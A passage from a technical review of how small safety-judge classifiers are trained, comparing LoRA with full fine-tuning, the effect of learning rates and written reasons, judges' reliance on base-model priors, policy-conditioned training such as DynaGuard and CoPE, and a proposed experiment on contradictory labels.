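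One condition for LoRA to match full fine-tuning is that the adapters cover all the layers, especially the MLP blocks, which hold most of a model's weights. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse, even with the same number of trainable weights. LoRA also needed a learning rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning. With large batches, LoRA sometimes did worse than full fine-tuning, and increasing the rank didn't help. This suggests that the gap came from the way a product of two matrices trains.

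The remaining condition is that the adapter has room for what the data teaches. Thinking Machines Lab cites an estimate that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. The rank-16 adapters that Alderete and colleagues trained as safety judges have 8.1 million parameters, so each could store about 16 million bits. Their 29,095 safe-or-unsafe labels contain at most 29,095 bits, so an adapter could store every label more than 500 times over. But an adapter with room for all the labels may still be unable to compute a missing concept such as "mismatch" for new prompts.

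Many earlier comparisons were unreliable because they didn't tune the learning rate. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 64 studies of LoRA variants and found that 46 reported results at a single learning rate. It also tested plain LoRA and nine variants at many rates. Each method performed within one or two percentage points of the others at its own best rate, though the best rates differed by up to a factor of ten.

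### LoRA and full fine-tuning on safety labels

Alderete and colleagues made the closest comparison for safety judges. They trained the 400-million-parameter encoder and decoder on the same 29,095 prompts, using either LoRA at rank 16 on every linear layer or full fine-tuning, which updates about fifty times as many weights. They ran most combinations with 15 random seeds. They set the learning rates in advance based on earlier research, at 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning. The table gives balanced accuracy on unfamiliar prompts from the same dataset.

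| Model and output | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Lead of full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, classification head | 82.6% | 84.6% | 2.1 points |
| Decoder, classification head | 78.0% | 80.8% | 2.8 points |
| Decoder, written verdict | 78.7% | 81.3% | 2.7 points |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | 82.7% | 82.6% | −0.1 points |
| Encoder, head, tuned learning rates | 84.4% | 84.1% | −0.4 points |

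In the first three rows, full fine-tuning leads by 2 to 3 points. If low rank had caused this gap, changing the learning rate should not have closed it. To test this, the researchers trained the encoder at six learning rates with each method and chose the best rate using a separate set of prompts. For both methods, the best rate was a quarter of the one they had fixed in advance.

LoRA was much more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning was. On the separate prompts, LoRA scored between 86.3% and 86.9% at the lower rates, 83.6% at the original rate and 68.0% at five times that rate. Full fine-tuning never fell below 83.2%. When the researchers repeated the main comparison with tuned rates, LoRA scored 0.4 points higher, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.75. They counted this difference as negligible because the whole interval lay within 2 points of zero, the limit they had set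 before the experiment.

At least for the encoder, the gap came from the learning rate, not the rank. The researchers didn't run the same search for the decoder, but when they halved LoRA's learning rate for the written verdict, accuracy rose by 1.7 points, more than half of the original gap.

### A reason after the verdict

LoRA also caught up when the decoder learned to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict. Ministral 3 8B Instruct, the larger model in the study, wrote the reasons used in training after seeing each prompt and its human label. Because the judge writes its verdict first, the reason can't influence the verdict when the judge is in use. Any benefit must come from how training on the reasons changes the weights.

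Accuracy rose by 4.0 points with LoRA and by 1.3 points with full fine-tuning, which was too little to distinguish from zero. The LoRA gain might have come from giving the model more text to learn, so Alderete and colleagues retrained the LoRA decoder with substitutes for the reasons.

| Text after the verdict | Balanced accuracy | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | – |
| The same sentence every time | 78.2% | none |
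| A reason for a different prompt | 80.3% | 42% |
| A reason for a different prompt with the same label | 81.1% | 60% |
| The reason for this prompt | 82.7% | 100% |

Extra length alone did not help. Reasons taken from other prompts kept part of the gain, but the rest depended on reasons that matched their prompts. Rank 16 therefore did not limit the decoder to 78.7%, because the same adapter did better with more informative training data. Some of the 4-point gain may only compensate for the untuned learning rate, since the version without reasons also improved at a lower rate.

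The reasons also bring in a second model's prior, because Ministral wrote them. A sentence explaining why a prompt is unsafe contains an idea of harm that a one-word label lacks. A judge trained on these reasons may therefore depend less on its own base model and more on Ministral.

### Outside the training distribution

On unfamiliar kinds of prompt, the LoRA and fully fine-tuned judges differed much less from each other than from the prompted 8B model. The table compares all of them on WildJailbreak (synthetic jailbreaks alongside plain and harmless prompts), ToxicChat, and the 15,000 harmless but alarming prompts from OR-Bench.

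| Judge | WildJailbreak accuracy | ToxicChat accuracy | Harmless but alarming prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, LoRA | 63.8% | 79.1% | 38% |
| Encoder, full | 69.6% | 82.4% | 27% |
| Decoder with a written verdict, LoRA | 55.7% | 76.8% | 66% |
| Decoder with a written verdict, full | 57.7% | 77.8% | 46% |
| Decoder with reasons, LoRA | 69.0% | 84.5% | 29% |
| Decoder with reasons, full | 68.7% | 86.3% | 34% |
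| Prompted 8B model | 73–78% | 78–84% | 2–3% |

The 8B model raised far fewer false alarms, and leniency alone doesn't explain this. When it gave only a verdict, it caught about 95% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, more than any of the trained judges. When Alderete and colleagues adjusted the thresholds of the judges with classification heads to catch as many harmful prompts as the 8B model, those judges still flagged 11 to 33 times as many harmless OR-Bench prompts as it did.

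Full fine-tuning can change every weight in any direction, so it should have removed most of this gap if rank were the main obstacle. It lowered the false-alarm rates of the judges trained without reasons, but they stayed at 27% or more. The differences between the two methods are uncertain, because false-alarm rates varied widely between seeds and these judges used the untuned learning rates.

Training on reasons made a larger difference. With LoRA, it reduced the decoder's false alarms from 66% to 29% and raised the share of toxic prompts caught from 82% to 88%. The base model, training prompts and rank were the same, so the base model could support a better separation of toxic prompts from others than it had learned from labels alone.

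### Which limit matters most for a judge

Adapter rank is probably not the main limit for ordinary safety labels. Rank 16 matched full fine-tuning on the encoder, and rank one was enough to teach larger models to refuse. In both cases the labels mostly match distinctions that language models tend to learn in pretraining, though the small models could not express them as verdicts before training. Rank is more likely to matter when a policy depends on a concept the base model lacks, but none of these experiments tested such a policy.

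Optimisation can severely limit a judge. LoRA, for example, fell to 68.0% at a high learning rate. But a developer can detect and fix this by trying several rates and measuring accuracy on familiar prompts.

A lack of suitable training data or of knowledge in the base model is harder to notice, because a judge can do well on familiar prompts and still fail on others. Results from Alderete and colleagues suggest that both matter. When both models were fully fine-tuned on the same labels with a classification head, the decoder flagged about twice as many harmless but alarming prompts as the encoder, so part of the problem lies in what a base model has learned. Adding reasons to the decoder's training changed its results by a similar amount, with the same base model. It is unclear how much of the 8B model's advantage comes from knowledge that the small models lack, since it differs from them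 in several other ways.

The match in accuracy between LoRA and full fine-tuning doesn't show that the two kinds of judge depend equally on the base model. One might repeat the base model's mistakes while the other makes an equal number of new ones.

Alderete and colleagues found a sign of such hidden differences when they converted the test prompts to capital letters. At the original learning rates, this widened full fine-tuning's lead on the encoder by 4.2 points, while on the decoder with a classification head, LoRA went from 2.8 points behind to 2.9 points ahead. The same base model had evidently learned to rely on different features of the text under the two methods. To find out which judge relied more on the prior, a researcher would have to fit a probe to the base model's activations and check which judge was more likely to repeat the probe's mistakes. Comparing each judge's mistakes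 with the untrained model's verdicts wouldn't work, because the untrained models performed no better than chance.

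## Can a judge be made to apply a definition of harm that contradicts its prior?

A judge can usually apply a definition unrelated to its prior, such as a ban on ball sports. When a definition in the prompt contradicts its prior, the judge often gives the same verdicts as before. Training on contradictory labels should change its verdicts more than a prompt does, but nobody appears to have measured how much more across several base models.

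Only prompts where a policy conflicts with the base model's prior can show whether the policy overrides that prior or merely steers it, because both would produce the same verdicts elsewhere. Suppose a company's policy and the prior agree on 950 of 1,000 test prompts. A judge that ignores the policy and follows the prior still scores 95%, so only the other 50 prompts can show whether the policy has any effect.

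### Changing the definition in the prompt

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* tested this with 13 judges, ten of them general models. Its standard definition covers misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual abuse, and violence and hate, and mostly treats neutral information on these topics as safe. The researchers then wrote two variants. The first counts everything about self-harm as safe and everything about sex as unsafe. The second counts any mention of the five topics as unsafe, so a judge has to flag even a request for self-harm support services.

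On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, although the new definitions required them to change more than 15%. Even if every change was correct, the judges made only about a third of the required changes.

Removing the standard definition from the prompt changed accuracy by at most about two points. The judges could evidently reach most of the verdicts that follow from it without reading it, so an ordinary accuracy test can't show whether a judge follows its instructions.

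The judges might have misunderstood the variants. To check, the researchers removed every mention of safety and asked the judges to sort the same texts into "category 1" and "category 2". The judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the variants. But the additional changes weren't always correct, as the balanced accuracies on the multilingual data show.

| Definition and text judged | "Safe" or "unsafe" | "1" or "2" |
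|---|---|---|
| First variant, prompts | 57.5% | 68.1% |
| First variant, prompts with responses | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Second variant, prompts | 54.1% | 55.9% |
| Second variant, prompts with responses | 68.4% | 49.4% |

Across all the datasets, the neutral labels improved accuracy in eight of ten comparisons. Part of the prior therefore seems to be attached to the word "unsafe" and to the idea of judging safety. But the neutral template also states, topic by topic, what belongs in each category, so clearer instructions may explain some of the improvement.

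The researchers also put two to four labelled examples in the prompt and swapped their labels, marking safe examples as unsafe and unsafe ones as safe. Swapping the labels lowered the average F1 from 0.71 to 0.69 on the multilingual prompts and from 0.65 to 0.57 on a sample from SORRY-Bench, where most of the drop came from a few of the weaker judges. A few contradictory labels in a prompt therefore rarely change a judge's verdicts.

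### Rigidity that comes from judge training

The ball-sports definition avoids a conflict with the prior, because there is no reason for a language model's prior to class football as either harmful or especially safe. Most of the 13 judges scored above 95% on 240 texts about ball sports, other sports and unrelated subjects. The exceptions included Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron Safety Guard, which developers had fine-tuned as safety judges. The researchers attribute these lower scores to strong safety priors. If they are right, training a model as a judge can itself produce a rigid prior, and a developer who starts from an existing guard model inherits it.

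A second test complicates this explanation for Llama Guard. The researchers kept the ball-sports definition but applied it to the multilingual prompts, none of which mention sport, so every prompt counted as safe, however dangerous. The Claude models, Tiny Aya and Nemotron still got more than 15% of them wrong, but Llama Guard did not. A judge that answered "safe" to everything under an unfamiliar definition would also fail to flag football and correctly pass dangerous requests. Llama Guard may have had trouble adopting a new concept of harm rather than giving up its old one. Nemotron did badly on both tests, which fits a rigid prior better than Llama Guard's results do.

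The third safety-tuned judge, gpt-oss-safeguard, did not stand out for failing either test. OpenAI trained it to apply written policies, while the other two learned from examples labelled under lists of hazards. This difference might explain the result, but the three judges also have different base models.

All these experiments changed only the prompt. They show how much a judge's existing weights keep it from following an instruction, but a judge that fails to apply a definition given in the prompt might still learn it from a few hundred labelled examples.

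### Training on contradictory labels

The training method closest to a direct test comes from *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a content-labelling model built on Gemma 2 9B. The method, called Contradictory Example Training, gives the same text opposite labels under policies that contradict each other, so the model has to read the policy to get both labels right.

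To see why this works against a fixed prior, suppose every training text appears twice, once with a policy that forbids it and once with a policy that allows it. A judge that ignores the policy gives both copies the same probability *p* of being unsafe. Its average training loss is

−½ [log p + log(1 − p)]

which is never lower than log 2 ≈ 0.69, the loss from guessing at random. Its accuracy is exactly 50%, whatever its prior. When every training example has the same policy, by contrast, ignoring the policy costs nothing, and a judge can do well by memorising which kinds of text get which label.

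Chakrabarti and colleagues report that their model matches or beats much larger models across seven areas of harm, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales. This shows that a 9-billion-parameter base model can learn to apply detailed policies accurately. But they used only one base model, so we can't tell whether another model's prior would have been harder to override.

Other developers use similar data. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a judge for text and images whose training examples are altered by editing the attached policy and recomputing the label, which turns some unsafe examples safe and some safe ones unsafe. Llama Guard's training included a simpler version of this method, but its altered examples only relaxed the policy, so the judge never had to flag content it would normally label safe.

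In all three cases, the policy is part of the judge's input. The judge learns to give different verdicts under different policies and can keep its original concept of harm for the policies that match it. Training a judge on reversed labels without any policy would be a harder test, because its only input would be the text being judged.

The closest results to that harsher test come from other kinds of model. Christian and colleagues used 360 prompt–answer pairs to replace Gemma's preference for "Love", and Lee, Lee and colleagues trained chat models to comply with harmful requests. Neither experiment required a model to classify dangerous text as safe. Llama Guard's adaptation to ToxicChat doesn't test this either, because its original definition of harm overlaps heavily with ToxicChat's.

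### Training on thousands of policies

Developers have also tried to make judges flexible by training them on many different rules. For *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) wrote roughly 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined these into 40,000 policies. Typical rules forbid discounts or require the chatbot to mention an industry award. Each training example contains a policy, a conversation, and a label for whether the chatbot broke any of the policy's rules. The test set, DynaBench, has 543 examples, and none of its rules appear in the training data.

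Qwen3-4B was trained on different data mixtures, usually with 40,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning and another 11,000 for reinforcement learning. The ordinary safety data came from four existing datasets, including WildGuard's.

| Training data for Qwen3-4B | F1, WildGuard | F1, DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Safety labels only | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| Varied policies only | 68.0 | 75.4 |
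| Half of each | 77.2 | 66.7 |
| Half of each, 80,000 examples for fine-tuning | 74.5 | 71.8 |

With the same base model and the same number of examples, training on safety labels raised the score on unseen rules by 6.6 points, while training on varied policies raised it by 48.7. So a judge that can't apply new rules isn't necessarily limited by its base model. Existing guards did poorly on the same test. Llama Guard 3 scored 13.1, even with the custom policy in its prompt. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) also found that Llama Guard 3 and 4 often passed web-agent activity that clearly broke the rules.

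The scores also suggest that the base model contributed a good deal. Training on business rules, with no list of safety categories, raised the WildGuard score from 41.0 to 68.0. The rules can't have taught the judge much about weapons or self-harm, so it probably learned to use information about them that Qwen already had. In *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026), a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before answering scored 53.3 on DynaBench without any judge training, compared with 23.0 for the ordinary version. Some of what policy training appears to teach may therefore be an ability that the base model already has but doesn't use when it answers immediately.

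Hoover and colleagues applied the same training recipe to three base model families and averaged the gains over all available sizes from 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Model family | Gain in F1, WildGuard | Gain in F1, DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 28.4 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 13.8 | 36.0 |
| Llama 3.2 | 35.4 | 21.3 |

All three families learned to apply unseen rules better, but the gains depend on where each family started. The paper doesn't report how often the trained judges agreed with one another, so their verdicts could be nearly identical or quite different.

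Most DynaBench rules are also unrelated to the prior rather than opposed to it. A language model has no strong prior about whether a shop should offer discounts, so learning to flag discounts is more like learning to flag ball sports. A few test policies do conflict with the prior. The "Anti Safety" category allows material that a judge might normally flag, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting, and "Ultra Safety" forbids language that ordinary safety policies allow. The 8-billion-parameter judge made the most errors in three other categories, which involved factual knowledge, rules with several clauses, and counting. This is only weak evidence that the prior was not the judge's main difficulty, because the 543 examples are spread over 16 categories.

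OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives a similar comparison for the company's own models. Each test text comes with several policies, and a judge gets credit only if it labels the text correctly under all of them. Policy training raised this score from 32.5% to 46.3% for the larger model and from 32.1% to 43.6% for the smaller one. With scoring this strict, a small gain in accuracy on each policy can produce a larger gain in the score. If each text came with five policies and errors were independent across policies, raising accuracy on each policy from 80% to 85% would raise the score from 33% to 44%.

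The report doesn't give the amount of training data, and both judges come from the same model family. OpenAI notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can outperform these judges. A company with one stable but unusual definition of harm may therefore get better results by training a classifier on labelled examples than by writing a policy for a flexible judge.

Training on rubrics, which are explicit scoring criteria, is closely related. *FairJudge* (2026) trains a general-purpose judge in three stages, starting with examples that include a rubric, but it does not study safety. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adds a new criterion every 100 training steps, but it trains only the model that writes the answers and uses a fixed copy of the base model as the judge. It therefore provides no evidence about whether training can change a judge's prior.

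### Does a trained judge follow the rule it cites?

A judge could still do well on unseen policies by learning what rule-breaking conversations tend to look like and flagging those, without checking which rules are in force. Li and colleagues tested for this by deleting only the rules that a conversation broke, which changed the correct verdict from "unsafe" to "safe".

Qwen3-4B gave the new correct verdict 64% of the time, and its reasoning version did so 82% of the time. DynaGuard-8B, which has had policy training, did so only 36% of the time. On another benchmark, reordering the rules lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%, although the order doesn't affect the correct answer. The researchers conclude that policy training weakened the model's ability to reason about policies.

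This is a second sign that judge training can create a rigid prior of its own, but the comparison is uneven. DynaGuard-8B's base model is the larger Qwen3-8B, which wasn't tested. Qwen3-4B also flags very little on DynaBench, so if the 64% includes conversations it had already passed before the deletion, some of its apparent flexibility is just leniency. All three models passed nearly everything when the researchers removed the whole policy, so DynaGuard's verdicts depended at least partly on having a policy. The presence of some rules may have been enough for it to flag a suspicious conversation.

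Li and colleagues then trained their own judge on 40,041 examples, using Qwen3-4B and a rank-128 adapter. They shuffled and resampled the rules so that the judge would almost never see the same policy list twice. On a version of DynaBench with shuffled and deleted rules, the judge was 72.2% accurate, barely ahead of DynaGuard-8B's 71.8%. On PolicyGuardBench, a set of web-agent tasks and policies that it hadn't trained on, its F1 was 77.9, compared with 53.5 for its base model. DynaGuard-4B reached 77.0 there, so choosing the policies more carefully added little to ordinary policy training.

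Training on policies doesn't always transfer this well. *UniGuard* (2026) added policy examples to the training data of a 0.6-billion-parameter judge. The judge's score rose from 64.8 to 70.3 on PolicyGuardBench, the source of the new examples, but improved only slightly on DynaBench and another benchmark. The difference might be because this judge is much smaller or because it already had other guard training.

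### The label that disappeared

Fine-tuning can completely remove a judge's earlier behaviour, as one small case shows. *Where did Controversial go?*, a short page from one company, describes three LoRA adapters trained on the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, the judge with a third label, "controversial". The training data had only two labels, and after about 11,272 updates, none of the three adapted judges produced "controversial" any more.

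One adapter changed only the attention matrices and another only the MLP blocks, and each removed the label. According to the page, the cause was therefore the two-label data rather than where the adapter was attached. The operator's setting for controversial content still appeared to work, but it no longer affected any verdict.

The adapters clearly overrode the judge's output behaviour. Removing them would bring the borderline label back, so in that sense they did not erase the judge's concept of a borderline case. It is unclear whether the judge still computes the distinction while an adapter is active, because the page reports no test of its internal activations.

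There is good reason to think it could. On every two-label example, standard training pushes down the score for "controversial", because that label is never correct. The push is proportional to the label's probability, so the score changes little once the label has become very unlikely. Suppose, with invented scores, that training subtracts 6 from the "controversial" score of every prompt and leaves the other labels' scores unchanged.

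| Request | Safe | Controversial, before → after | Unsafe | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to pick a lock | 2 | 3 → −3 | 1 | controversial → safe |
| How to make a cake | 5 | 0 → −6 | −2 | safe → safe |

The judge no longer returns the verdict "controversial", but it still scores that label higher for the lock than for the cake. Adding 6 to the label's score would restore the old verdicts exactly. If training had made the two scores equal, no such correction could have recovered the distinction.

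To test whether the adapted judge still distinguishes controversial prompts from others, a researcher could check whether it gives higher "controversial" scores to the prompts that the original Qwen3Guard labelled controversial. If it doesn't, a probe trained on the original judge's activations and then frozen might still find the distinction in the adapted judge's activations. The researcher could also retrain the adapted judge with all three labels. If it relearned the missing label from far fewer examples than a model that had never used that label, the distinction probably survived in some form.

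Similar tests would show whether a judge trained to label questions about dangerous doses as safe still represents those questions as dangerous. If it does, later training or an unusual prompt might bring back the old behaviour.

### A decisive experiment

The published experiments don't settle this question. An experiment that did would have to vary the base model, the labels and the training method together, then test the judges on cases the training data didn't cover.

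An experiment could start with four base models, a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version from each of two developers. Comparing the two versions would show how much of the resistance to a new definition comes from the developer's safety training. Before training any judge, the researcher would measure each model's prior on every topic, using both the relative probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" and a linear probe, to confirm that the new labels contradict that prior.

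The contradictory labels should do more than reverse the verdicts on a whole topic, because a judge could learn to pass everything that mentions medicine. A better set of labels could come from a poison-information line. The line exists to answer questions about overdoses, so those are labeled safe. Its staff want a pharmacist to answer questions about routine prescriptions, so the judge has to flag those. Most models probably consider overdoses more dangerous than routine prescriptions, and a judge can't reverse that order just by changing its threshold.

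A second set of labels would agree with the prior, and a third would follow a neutral rule, such as flagging ball sports but not other sports. The neutral set is needed because any new rule takes some data to learn. To make the comparison fair, the researcher would choose tasks that are equally easy for a word-count classifier and use the same proportion of unsafe labels in each set.

The prior's resistance could then be measured in training examples:

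resistance = examples needed with contradictory labels / examples needed with neutral labels

where both numbers are for the same accuracy on new prompts. If a judge reaches 90% after 400 neutral examples but needs 3,200 contradictory ones, its resistance is 8. A value near 1 would mean that the prior offers hardly any resistance.

For each base model and label set, the researcher would train judges on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, using adapters of rank 1, 16 and 128 as well as full fine-tuning. With three seeds per combination, that makes 576 judges (4 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 3). Each method needs its own learning rate. A smaller comparison could replace "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" to test whether neutral labels help in training as they did in prompts.

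The test prompts should include rewordings of the trained questions and related questions that are not in the training data. For the poison line, a related question might be about a child who has swallowed detergent. The prompts should also include unrelated requests, such as those about weapons, to check whether the training damaged the rest of the judge's concept of harm.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests judges that read a policy by pairing the same image with two policies that require opposite verdicts. A judge gets credit only if it is right under both, so one that ignores the policy scores zero and one that guesses at random scores 25%. The benchmark also has a separate set of policy definitions that don't appear in training.

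The main outcomes would point to different explanations.

| Result on new prompts | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Contradictory labels take no more data than neutral ones | The labels override the prior easily |
| They take more data but reach the same accuracy | The prior slows learning but doesn't prevent it |
| Low-rank adapters level off early and full fine-tuning doesn't | The adapter limits what the labels can change |
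| All methods level off early, at different points for different base models | Each base model's prior limits the judge |
| The judge follows the labels on overdoses but flags the detergent question | The labels override the prior only on the topics they cover |

The third result seems unlikely for a concept that the model already represents along one direction, because a rank-one change can reverse that direction. The last result seems more plausible, because judges trained on the same labels diverge on unfamiliar prompts. If it occurred, the judge would be safe to use only on topics its developers had labeled.

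A judge that followed every contradictory label might still depend on its base model's concept of harm, since it could compute the old verdict and reverse it. Removing the base model's harm direction from the judge's activations would test this. If the judge could then no longer apply the new labels, it was using the old concept to produce the opposite verdict. If it could still apply them, it had probably learned to recognise overdose questions in some other way.

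Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Hoover and colleagues varied the base model but mostly used rules that don't conflict with the prior. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained on contradictory labels with one base model. Alderete and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on labels that largely match ordinary ideas of harm. A first version could need far fewer than 576 judges. It could compare two base models, contradictory and neutral labels, two amounts of data, and rank-16 adapters and full fine-tuning. With three seeds per combination, that would take 48 training runs, plus those for choosing the learning rates.
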